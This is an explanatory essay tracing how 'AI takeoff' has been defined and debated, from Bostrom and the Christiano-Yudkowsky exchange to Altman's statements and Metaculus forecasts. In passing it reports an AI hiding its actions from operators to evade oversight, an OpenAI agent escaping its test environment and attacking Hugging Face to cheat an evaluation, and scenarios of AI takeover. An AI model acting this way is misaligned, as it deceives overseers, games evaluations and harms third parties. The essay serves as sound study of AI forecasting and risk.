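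The guide uses Google to show why improving a single tool gives a company little feedback. If employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching the web, a search engine that is 10 percent faster saves them 0.05 percent of their time, and even an instant one would save only 0.5 percent. Google would get strong feedback only by improving nearly everything its employees do. The same limit applies to AI research. An AI that instantly did half the work could at most double the pace, because people would still have to do the other half at the old speed. An AI that did all of the work would not have this limit, so automating the last few tasks could speed up research far more than automating the earlier ones.

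Bostrom's reasons for low recalcitrance may no longer apply by the time an AI nears human level, a problem that also came up in the reading group's discussion. If reading the internet makes an AI much more capable, its developers will probably have it do so long before then, as happened with GPT-3 and other language models. Similarly, a small, cheap project could suddenly buy a thousand times more hardware, but a company that already spends billions on it could not.

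More effort may also achieve less than Bostrom supposed. The guide compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply in the early 1980s, with several measures of progress in the technology. It finds surprisingly little relationship between them, and some of the progress curves are almost straight. This is only one example, though, and research can take years to produce results. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues more broadly that both Bostrom's and Chalmers's arguments rest on implausible growth assumptions.

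### Christiano's economic definition

Intelligence is hard to measure, but economists estimate world output every year. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) therefore defined takeoff by economic growth. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over some four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling would also come before a two-year doubling. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within one year without having first doubled within four.

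The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise the definition would be useless, because an economy that doubles in 2040 has also at least doubled over the four years from 2037 through 2040, as long as it didn't shrink over the first three. At least one early reader assumed the intervals could overlap and thought the definition was true of any growing economy.

Christiano's slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Doubling in four years requires average growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. At about 3 percent, a typical rate for the world economy, doubling takes 23 years.

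A simple model in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a path of this kind. In the model, AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the world economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output. Over the previous four years, AI output grows from almost nothing to match human output, and human output grows too, so the economy has already doubled once.

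Tripling is roughly the dividing line. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the economy doubles in the year AI goes from 1/8 of human output to 10/8. Four years before the start of that year, AI output was about 1/80,000 of human output, so it added little to the total. In both cases, the table starts human output at 100 and lets it grow by 3 percent a year.

| End of year | World output if AI output triples yearly | Growth | World output if AI output grows tenfold yearly | Growth |
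|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 107 | 6% | 103 | 3% |
| 2 | 119 | 11% | 106 | 3% |
| 3 | 147 | 24% | 111 | 4% |
| 4 | 225 | 53% | 127 | 14% |
| 5 | 454 | 102% | 257 | 103% |

The takeoff is slow if AI output triples each year, because world output more than doubles over the first four years before doubling again in the fifth. It is fast if AI output grows tenfold each year, because world output rises by only 27 percent in four years before it doubles in the fifth. Even in the slow takeoff, annual growth in world output goes from 6 to 102 percent within five years. Real AI would not be a perfect substitute for people, so output would lag behind what AI could do if factories still needed human builders or inspectors.

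The table also shows why Christiano thought a slow takeoff would have larger effects sooner. In both economies, year 5 is the first year in which output doubles. But by the end of year 4, the slow-takeoff economy is more than three-quarters larger than the fast-takeoff one. AI has been visibly transforming it for several years by then, while the fast-takeoff economy has had only one unusual year.

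Christiano argues that takeoff will be slow because someone will probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent one, and the slightly worse AI would already transform the world. People would have a financial reason to build it. If a company can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could profitably have raised half as much six months earlier to train one that merely transformed it.

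Humans and chimpanzees seem to contradict the second premise, because chimpanzees have only slightly worse brains but hardly any of the impact. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or engineering. He expected the usefulness of AI to rise more steadily because developers would aim for it throughout. He similarly argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it.

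### The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's essay section by section in an online chat, and Christiano joined him that evening. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* summarises the two positions as a continuous ramping up of AI versus a "phase change". Much of the argument in the published text (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) is about what each of them is predicting.

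Yudkowsky's first objection was to the claim that a slow takeoff has larger effects sooner. The table above compares two economies that reach their first one-year doubling at the same time. But people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence to come later, so the larger effects they predict might also arrive later, counting from 2021. Christiano's comparison holds if the date of superintelligence is fixed, which Yudkowsky denied.

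Yudkowsky then rejected economic growth as a gauge. Christiano had described fast takeoff as growth jumping from 3 percent to 3,000 percent a year without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky expected no such jump in the statistics because, in his main scenario, growth stays at around 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone and economic measurement ends. He was willing to argue that no four-year doubling of output would come first, which makes his scenario fast by Christiano's definition if an AI's use of the solar system counts as output. But he thought the definition obscured what he believed.

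Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay ordinary partly because a lack of intelligence is often not what limits it. He argued that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but companies then waited years for permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change little. Laws also restrict house building and migration, and smarter software would not remove those restrictions. He thought an AI might have to be powerful enough to get around governments before it could greatly raise output, and that such an AI could also end the world. Christiano listed things he thought AI could still improve, including factories, solar panels, robots and semiconductors. He accepted that some countries would refuse to build them but thought it improbable that all would.

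An enormous change can also barely show up in output statistics, even when nobody blocks it. Suppose people spend their money equally on two kinds of goods, and AI makes one kind ten times cheaper. The original basket now costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same money buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes those goods 10,000 times cheaper, the same money still buys just under twice as much. Output measured with this fixed basket is therefore only slightly higher with the far more powerful technology.

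The two men disagreed even more deeply about whether a slightly worse AI has slightly smaller effects. Yudkowsky compared an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, almost none are left after 10,000 generations. If it produces 1.001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start, even though the two reactors have nearly identical designs. In the same way, he argued, an AI that could hide only 95 percent of what it was doing from its operators would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything could act freely. Yudkowsky also pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

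These examples show that Christiano's premise isn't true of every technology, but they don't show that it is false of AI. Christiano replied that what matters is how fast AI is improving when it overtakes people. He expected AI's contribution to research to rise until it matched the human contribution. AI should then be improving at about the human pace, perhaps doubling its impact in a year, and only later in six months and then three. He asked why AI would overtake people only once it could double in ten seconds. He argued that if one system could go FOOM in a day, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier and gone first. In the reactor analogy, the question is how quickly AI passes from 0.999 to 1.001 and how long each generation takes.

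Christiano allowed for exceptions. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. He also said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. His argument relies on heavy, steady investment giving competitors time to find the easy improvements first. Yudkowsky thought money often went to the wrong place. Governments had spent vast sums on military research before a small group built the first nuclear reactor, and he thought a world-ending AI might likewise be an odd prototype at the edge of a trillion-dollar industry.

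Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test of their disagreement. Christiano expected a year of 10 percent growth in world output before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this would fit Christiano's view much better than his own, though his own did not rule it out. Christiano also expected earnings from Codex, OpenAI's new program for writing code, to climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. Christiano complained, reasonably, that someone who allowed for both outcomes could not claim credit for either. But a view can be hard to test and still be correct, and Yudkowsky's most distinctive predictions concerned a period that he did not expect anyone to survive. They later found that they could bet on AI's performance at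 the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What the definitions measure

By then the words "fast" and "slow" referred to several different quantities. AI Impacts, a research group that looked for historical precedents, noted that even the criteria for whether a takeoff had happened were generally ambiguous. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* separates two quantities that people often merge. "Capabilities takeoff speed" is how quickly AI improves around human level, and "impact takeoff speed" is how quickly its effect on the world grows. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, AI has almost no economic impact until its capabilities are already overwhelming.

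Discontinuity is a separate concept. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who measures a jump by the number of years of past progress it contains. If test scores usually rise by 5 points a year and a new system raises them by 50 at once, the discontinuity is ten years. A takeoff is continuous if AI roughly follows the trend that people would have extrapolated. Choosing that trend is difficult, since someone who extrapolated from the 1700s would have missed the Industrial Revolution. The guide also describes Tobias Baumann's proposal to track how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises, which avoids having to say when AI reaches human level.

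| Definition | What it measures | Fast, hard or discontinuous | Slow, soft or continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Duration from human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries |
| Grace | Discontinuity, in years of past progress | A jump well above the trend | Progress close to the trend |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Duration and locality | One AI far surpasses everything else in weeks or hours | Anything else |
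| Hanson | Locality | One project outgrows the rest of the world | Many projects advance together, even if output doubles in months |
| Christiano | Economic growth | Output doubles in one year with no earlier four-year doubling | A four-year doubling comes first |
| Baumann | AI's share of economic activity | The share rises quickly | The share rises gradually |

*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds a "no takeoff" position, in which AI never pushes growth to very high levels, perhaps 30 percent a year. Christiano's criterion does not handle this position well, because it depends on which doubling comes first, and a one-year doubling may never come.

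The same future can be fast by one of these definitions and slow by another. Suppose AI systems below human level spread through the economy, and world output doubles between the start of 2040 and the end of 2043. In January 2044 one company's AI reaches human level, and two days later it is superintelligent. Output then doubles within the year. Christiano would call this a slow takeoff because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. Bostrom would call it fast because the step from human level to superintelligence took two days, and Hanson would recognise it as the local explosion he considered unlikely.

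### The dispute over "slow" and "fast"

Christiano's usage also confuses newcomers, who hear "slow takeoff" and imagine decades in which governments can adapt, whereas he was describing a few years of extraordinary change. A slow takeoff in his sense may even finish earlier than a fast one, because AI that is already useful helps researchers build better AI. Some LessWrong users worry that policymakers will mistake "slow" for a prediction that powerful AI is far off, so they want to replace "slow" and "fast" with "smooth" and "sharp". They would also accept the older "soft" and "hard", but they doubt that people will keep saying "continuous" and "discontinuous", which have too many syllables.

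Others on the forum think the new words have the same fault. "Smooth" still sounds steady and manageable, but AI could improve along a smooth curve and still go from human level to superintelligence in a month. Neither word conveys whether one company or many will have the most advanced AI, which matters more to some people. Any pair of opposites also leaves out most of what people need to know. It is more precise to name a starting point and an end point and estimate the time between them, for example from AI that triples the pace of research to AI that outperforms the best human scientists at everything they do.

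## How the term spread after transformer language models

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, people still usually pictured a fast takeoff as one program rewriting itself. Neither model rewrote itself, and GPT-2 had no part in designing GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers improved on GPT-2 by making GPT-3 much larger, and the older definitions of fast takeoff hardly mentioned this kind of progress.

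### Scaling and the self-improving program

Machine learning did have something close to machines designing machines in neural architecture search, where a program tries many network designs and keeps the best performers. Branwen had once been very interested in it as a way to turn computing power into better AI without waiting for human experts. When he reread his notes for *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* in 2022, he concluded that this work had wasted computing power, because researchers got better results by enlarging a standard model.

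Scaling was also open to anyone with enough money. Within two years of GPT-3, several organisations had trained their own versions, Facebook was releasing one publicly, and both DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. This looked more like Hanson's many competing projects than Yudkowsky's single AI that leaves everyone else behind. A self-rewriting program might complete a round of improvement in a week, but a company that wants a model 100 times larger has to raise the money, wait for the chips, then train the model for weeks or months. A successful model can help pay for the next one, but this feedback is slow, and competitors benefit from it too.

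Even with scaling, Branwen expected "patchiness and abruptness" in what AI could do and who could use it. He thought AI agents might go "overnight" from one of the field's most awkward areas to a ready-made product. He also suggested a small self-improvement loop, in which a language model writes difficult questions for itself, picks the answers it gives most often and trains on them.

LessWrong users adapted the takeoff argument to the new models. In a 2023 comment on *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one user described an automated search for better AI designs. If each candidate cost about $10 million to train, testing 1,000 of them would cost $10 billion, or a little less if they shared parts. The commenter expected AI companies to try something at least this good within three to five years, given enough funding, and called the process self-amplifying, but did not expect it to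 "foom overall" because computing power, accurate scientific data and robots would be limited.

The commenter who gave fast takeoff a 1 to 5 percent chance had a different reason. They argued that the brain is already close to the limits of computation and ordinary computers have little room to surpass it. Newcomers still found the original picture natural. A third reader, who was "not a technical person", asked whether an AGI running on a supercomputer wouldn't become superintelligent almost immediately.

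### Scott Alexander's account of April 2022

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had watched the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky as a new reader in 2008. In April 2022 he explained the later debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano to general readers in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten post that combines scattered posts and chat logs into one story. He thought Hanson's position had become less relevant because Hanson expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains, and machine learning had advanced much faster than uploading. Christiano was now the leading gradualist, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

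Alexander quoted Christiano's definition about economic doublings, but he also offered a more memorable description, in which a slow takeoff was a "gradual exponential curve" and a fast one was "sudden FOOM". He described Yudkowsky's version as lasting anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 of weeks or hours rather than years, so the popular account allowed for a much longer fast takeoff.

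Alexander then explained why the speed of takeoff matters. If takeoff is slow, people will see that something enormous is happening before it becomes catastrophic. They can test AI that is slightly below human level and get governments involved, but no single group will control the outcome. If takeoff is fast, experts may still be saying that powerful AI is 30 years away when it arrives. Researchers would need a complete theory of how to make it safe without having learned by trial and error, but the first team to build it would control the whole process. He concluded that people who expect a slower takeoff should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on influencing governments and companies.

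He imagined an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, to show how smooth growth can still feel abrupt. Its IQ reaches 24 after five years, 73 after six and 219 after seven. The growth rate never changes, but the AI leads only to minor research papers in the early years and then transforms society in the last one. The example shows why Christiano's historical graphs did not impress Yudkowsky, who thought that people often discover only afterwards which measure makes progress look smooth.

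Alexander also connected takeoff to language models. The steps from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each involved a roughly fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second led to science and nuclear weapons. He wrote that companies might repeat GPT-3's hundredfold increase in parameters every few years with modest results, until one new model conquers the world. In this version of a fast takeoff, the decisive jump comes from an ordinary training run. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky instead expected it to come from a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, rather than from a larger GPT-3.

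Christiano's answer persuaded Alexander to give the chimpanzee example little weight. Alexander compared evolution to a company that designs excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies, by contrast, have sales in mind from the start.

### OpenAI's use of the term from 2023

OpenAI's February 2023 post on AGI brought the term to readers who had never followed these debates. OpenAI used it in a fairly traditional sense, for the speed of progress from the first AGI to more powerful successors, but treated that speed as something people could partly choose. It said AI developers might need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments, and that the most advanced projects should at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. It presented its own releases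 as part of the same plan, saying a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to adapt.

Critics noticed that this theory of takeoff suited a company that was already selling AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander compared the post to an imaginary ExxonMobil statement promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A LessWrong commenter argued that the release of ChatGPT had brought AGI closer and made rival companies less likely to cooperate. Another commenter later pointed out that Altman was raising money to manufacture more AI chips, which would increase the compute overhang he had said he wanted to avoid.

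*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a forum post that examines the argument, considers it plausible that the overhang is smaller now than it will be later. It also mentions ways that people might enlarge the overhang, including a moratorium on large training runs, which would let unused computing power build up. Starting early leaves researchers less time before takeoff, so the case for an early, slow takeoff also requires the extra time during takeoff to be worth more than the time they lose.

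OpenAI later moved further from the idea of a sudden jump. According to The Decoder, the company said it now expected AGI to arrive through a series of steady improvements rather than one breakthrough, and that it wanted to learn about safety from the systems it already had.

### Altman's statements in the press and on social media

In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He said it might be about how hard it is to know when "the critical moment in the takeoff" happens. Fox Business wrote in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman rings in 2025 with cryptic, concerning tweet* that "takeoff" probably meant the point at which the singularity begins. This explanation treats takeoff as a moment rather than a period and leaves out its speed.

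Five months later, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote on his personal blog that "the takeoff has started." He expected gradual changes that would add up to something big over a few decades, not superintelligence within days, and he thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He based the claim partly on AI tools that were helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He acknowledged that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code without help.

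Altman described progress as one smooth exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks this way from every point on it. If something doubles each year, then in any year it is eight times larger than it was three years earlier and will be eight times larger again three years later. The shape of the curve therefore can't show that a takeoff began in 2025 rather than in 2015 or 1975.

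Fortune (2025) described Altman's "event horizon" as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and said new research suggested he might be right. Altman's own wording was weaker, describing scientists using AI to improve AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thanked him for publishing his views but thought the essay was meant to persuade people that everything would be fine, when the default outcome was the opposite. prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, complained that others had "mindlessly copied" Altman. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had said later that summer that his company was seeing "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, and Elon Musk had then announced that the singularity was here.

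By February 2026 Altman expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", according to an interview reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He connected this to AI that OpenAI was using internally to speed up its research. He now seemed to mean the rate of progress towards superintelligence, which is closer to the traditional meaning, but he didn't say how long he expected the takeoff to take or how long he had originally expected.

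In July Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and Musk made a similar claim. Fortune (2026) linked both remarks to an incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected Altman's claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The incident was serious evidence about how well OpenAI controlled its agents, but it provided little information about how quickly AI was improving.

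Altman was less confident about the economy. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 he had told the podcaster Adam Grant that eventually "the whole economy transforms". In August 2026, according to CTech, he admitted that he had misjudged how fast AI would do this, and said the reason was that people and companies find it hard to change their habits. CTech was sceptical of this explanation because it came after a quarter of relatively modest revenue growth. Even so, someone can consistently expect a faster takeoff in AI's capabilities and a slower one in its impact.

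### Automated AI research and the feedback loop

Many people who still expect a fast takeoff reply that scaling only delayed Good's feedback loop. A language model can take part in such a loop without editing its own parameters, by writing the code for an experiment, running it, analysing the result and suggesting changes to the next training run. The next model should then be better at the same work. In this version, the whole research process improves itself, and the company's staff gradually do less of it.

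Alexander's essay includes Yudkowsky's version of the speed explosion. Chip density had been doubling about every 18 months, but engineers who thought a million times faster could do the same work in about 47 seconds if nothing else slowed them down. Alexander notes that other things would slow them down. For language models, the obvious one is the training run, which takes just as long however quickly the researchers think. To get around this, AI would have to find ways to get the same results from less computation, or help build more chips.

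*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is a prominent example of this reasoning. In it, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman AI researcher, then superintelligent, with only months between steps because each stage speeds up the next. The forecasters acknowledged that the dates were very uncertain. A takeoff of several months is moderate by Bostrom's definition, but it fits the classic fast view that Cotra described for Planned Obsolescence. Cotra adds that AI's abilities could rise smoothly throughout such a takeoff, even if people outside the AI companies felt a sudden change when new physical technology arrived.

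OpenAI said in September 2026 that agents were doing much of the work its research teams used to need help with, but that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue (Fortune, 2026). This is a feedback loop of the kind Good described, except that people are still part of it. It would not meet Yudkowsky's August 2001 definition of a hard takeoff, which requires an AI to improve itself without significant human input.

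### Looser meanings

Others dropped both the short duration and the self-improving AI. David Shapiro, who writes as daveshap and makes videos about AI, recognised that "fast takeoff" had meant a change over days or hours, but said his own definition would have been closer to AI continuing "to progress exponentially and unabated".

His evidence was data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. Shapiro fitted a curve that rises faster than an exponential. On that curve, AI would succeed half the time at tasks of more than 850 hours by mid-2027 and nearly 60,000 hours by mid-2028, or about five months and 29 years of full-time human work. Shapiro counted this as a fast takeoff even though it would take three years. A curve fitted to much shorter tasks is weak evidence about tasks that take decades, but much slower growth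 would still meet his definition.

He also wrote that to some sceptics, "slow takeoff" means AGI is decades away. That is a timeline rather than a takeoff speed. *Is o3 AGI?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a model OpenAI released in 2025, used the phrase "Early AI Takeoff" in its title. The episode also discussed recursive self-improvement, but the title applied "takeoff" to a product launch.

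| Date | Who used the term | Main audience | What takeoff meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Astral Codex Ten | General blog readers | If fast, a sudden FOOM over hours to a few years |
| February 2023 | OpenAI | The public and governments | Progress from the first AGI to more powerful successors |
| January 2025 | Fox Business | Business news readers | The point where the singularity begins |
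| 2025 | *AI 2027* | People interested in AI forecasts | Automated research leading to superintelligence within months |
| June 2025 | Altman | The public | A gradual process that has already started |
| About 2025 | daveshap | His readers and viewers | If fast, exponential progress that continues for years |

These differences affect what counts as evidence. If AI improved quickly and steadily for five years and no system ever leapt far ahead of the others, that would not be a fast takeoff by Yudkowsky's 2008 definition, but by Shapiro's it would have been one for all five years. Shapiro complained that a term covering both meanings had become basically useless, but he thought "super-exponential progression of model autonomy" was too long to replace it.

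### Counts of usage and scholarship on hype

These examples show who used the term and how, but not how common it became. No count of its use in web searches, forum tags or text collections has turned up for the years since GPT-2. Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway, because searches for "takeoff" include aircraft, and the membership of r/singularity would measure interest in AI much better than use of one word. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read *The Gentle Singularity*. Altman used "takeoff" only once in the essay and did not define it, so many of those readers may have seen the word without learning what others had meant by it.

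Research on hype offers one explanation for why a vague meaning might spread. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) uses "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change too far in the future to check now. Deep hype can keep attracting attention and investment for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. Vagueness helps because a broad promise appeals to more people and is easier to revise than a promise about something specific, such as insulin. The paper is about AGI in general, but the claim that "the takeoff has started" fits the description well. Almost any further progress can seem to confirm that claim if it has no duration or end point.

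Belsunces Gonçalves analyses statements by people who promote AGI and connects them to venture capital. This connection gives a motive for making such claims but doesn't show whether they are true. Altman also made some predictions that people could check fairly soon, such as AI systems that produce novel insights in 2026. The connection to venture capital explains the spread of "takeoff" after ChatGPT better than its origin. Vinge and Yudkowsky were using the word on a mailing list in 1998, and several of the people who did most to define it wanted AI companies to slow down. Belsunces Gonçalves groups AGI's champions together as cyberlibertarians and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) who reject democratic regulation. That description doesn't fit Alexander's essay well, since the prospect of a slow takeoff is a reason there to work on government policy.

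## Numerical forecasts and surveys from 2022

In April, Gaensbauer (2022) observed in *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* that several hundred longtermists seemed to expect smarter-than-human AI much sooner than they had before. Gaensbauer had read dozens of their opinions, which almost never gave a number. People who replied pointed mainly to Metaculus. Within months, a survey of AI researchers and a tournament for forecasters added more figures. A few of the questions also covered what would happen after advanced AI arrived.

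### The two Metaculus questions on AGI

Metaculus has two questions that people report as its AGI forecast. The easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020), opened on 18 January 2020. Much of the confusion about it comes from its original title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which lacked the word "weakly". The stricter question also appears on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, as *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*. The table compares the tests.

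| | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, while judges try hard to unmask the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Score 90% on sentences whose pronouns require common sense to interpret | Score at least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
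| Problems | Match the 75th percentile of students on SAT mathematics, reading images of the exam pages | Solve 90% of interview-level programming problems with a single answer to each |
| Games or robotics | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions |

In both cases one system has to pass every test and be able to explain what it is doing, so a chatbot joined to a separate game-playing program wouldn't qualify. A system could pass all four of the weaker tests without being able to do most people's jobs. The stricter tests are closer to the usual meaning of AGI, mainly because they include the model car, but they don't cover all human work.

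### How the two forecasts moved

A blogger repeatedly checked the community median for the weak question between April and December 2022 and added the results to *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022). A reply to Gaensbauer gave the medians for both questions on 20 April. The table combines these figures with other dated readings of the community median.

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | Stricter AGI question |
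|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | |
| August 2020 | 2032 | |
| October 2021 | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | 2042 | 2055 |
| April 2022, before the 19th | 2036, then 2033 | |
| 20 April 2022 | 2032 | 2045 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
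| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Reports from 2022 seem to contradict each other because some cite the weak question and others the stricter one. The claim that AGI had jumped six years closer, to 2036, concerned the weak question, whose forecast was falling from 2042 to 2033. *Do recent breakthroughs mean transformative AI is coming sooner than we thought?*, published by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, reported a fall from 2055 to 2040 for "artificial general intelligence". This fits only the stricter question, whose forecast was 2045 in late April and 2040 at the end of October, since the forecast for the weak question was already 2029 by June.

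These forecasts were also very uncertain. On 20 April the middle half of the weak forecast ran from 2026 to 2044, and the middle half of the stricter one from 2032 to 2067. The same reply to Gaensbauer listed a third Metaculus question, on when AI could develop AI software. Its median was 2032 and its middle half ran from 2026 to 2045, almost the same as for weakly general AI. Metaculus users therefore expected AI to start contributing to Good's feedback loop at about the time it passed the weaker tests, and well before it passed the stricter ones.

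### Why the forecasts moved in spring 2022

*Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* quotes Scott Alexander, who called the April fall the sharpest correction in the weak question's two-year history. He suggested that DALL-E 2, PaLM and Chinchilla had caused it. He also mentioned a despairing post by Yudkowsky that had frightened many LessWrong users that month. He worried about an information cascade, in which members of a small community become more confident by copying one another.

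Gato came out on 12 May, between the community forecasts of 2032 and 2029, and one forecaster explained in a forum comment why it mattered so much. The forecaster had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to build one system that handled both language and games. If that combination never became a popular research topic, AI might be able to pass each test years before any single system could pass them all. Gato combined those skills, and the forecaster, who had predicted 2034 when the community forecast was 2042, moved to 2026.

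That is a sensible response to the question as Metaculus worded it, but much weaker evidence about AGI in the ordinary sense, because most of the change concerned whether researchers would attempt an unusual combination of tasks. The same forecaster admitted deferring somewhat to the community's view, as forecasters would in a cascade.

### Objections to the Metaculus numbers

Forum users quickly pointed out that the weak criteria were too easy. One described them as four tasks that AI had already almost solved and warned that a system could pass them and still be far from able to automate all human work.

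Another noticed that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. If the newcomers already expected early dates, the median could fall without anyone changing their mind. As a rough check, suppose every forecaster gives one date and all 70 newcomers give very early ones. The new median is then the date by which only 38 percent of the original group expected AGI. If the group's forecasts are spread over decades, that date could easily be several years earlier than the old median.

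When 80,000 Hours gave more weight to forecasters with the best records, the stricter median still fell by 11 years instead of 15, so newcomers with no record can't explain most of the drop. In an informal poll of people interested in AI safety, several reported no change, and the average median moved only about two to five years earlier. 80,000 Hours thought this shift was smaller partly because the Metaculus crowd was catching up with insiders who already expected AGI early.

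The forecasts were also volatile. The weak median had been 2032 in August 2020, then moved later for much of the period before the 2022 fall, so the fall alone was weak evidence of a breakthrough. Another forum user thought that one of the AGI forecasts had started moving earlier in December 2021, before Chinchilla, PaLM or Gato, although others found the data too noisy to identify a month. Someone then fitted a line to the forecasts made since the start of 2022. The expected date was moving earlier by 16 years per year, and extending the line put the arrival of AGI at 31 October 2023.

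Metaculus has a reasonable record on settled questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, including 56 about AI. Metaculus forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. Most such questions run for a month or a year, so the record provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2040.

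### The Metaculus forecasts after 2022

No system had settled either question by late October 2026. Shortly after the release of ChatGPT, The Decoder had reported a median forecast of January 2026 for the weak question, which proved too early by the question's own criteria. The 2022 medians that fell between 2027 and 2032 remained possible. In October 2026, the Metaculus median for the weak question was 3 September 2027, within two months of the median on 9 December 2022, despite almost four years of rapid progress in between.

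The awkward tests probably explain part of this. One trader in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge test and the requirement for a unified system. AI companies have little reason to train their best language models on an old Atari game, so the question may stay open long after they could have trained those models to pass.

The median forecast for the stricter question changed much more, from 2040 in October 2022 to October 2032 in July 2026 and November 2030 in October 2026. The two medians were 13 years apart in April 2022 and are now about three years apart. The median for the weak question also fell by almost a year between July and October 2026, so the 2026 figures aren't stable either.

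Unlike those two questions, another on Metaculus measures takeoff by asking how many months will pass between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In October 2026, the median among 357 forecasters was 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from about eight months to almost ten years. An older copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, with fewer forecasters on the main question, lists 42.2 months, along with 19.7 months to a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions. A gap of 28 months is a soft takeoff by LessWrong's definition and a moderate one by Bostrom's, though the gap starts at weak AGI, which is below human level by most standards.

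Medians from different groups can't really be added, but doing so here suggests that many forecasters are thinking about each question separately. Adding 28 months to the median for the weak AGI question gives January 2030 for superintelligence. That is ten months before the median for the stricter AGI question, which requires a machine that could assemble the model car.

### The AI Impacts survey of researchers

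AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, 738 of them answered at least part of the survey, a response rate of 17 percent. The respondents knew the technology well, but they were not trained forecasters, and researchers with strong views about AI's future may have been more likely to reply.

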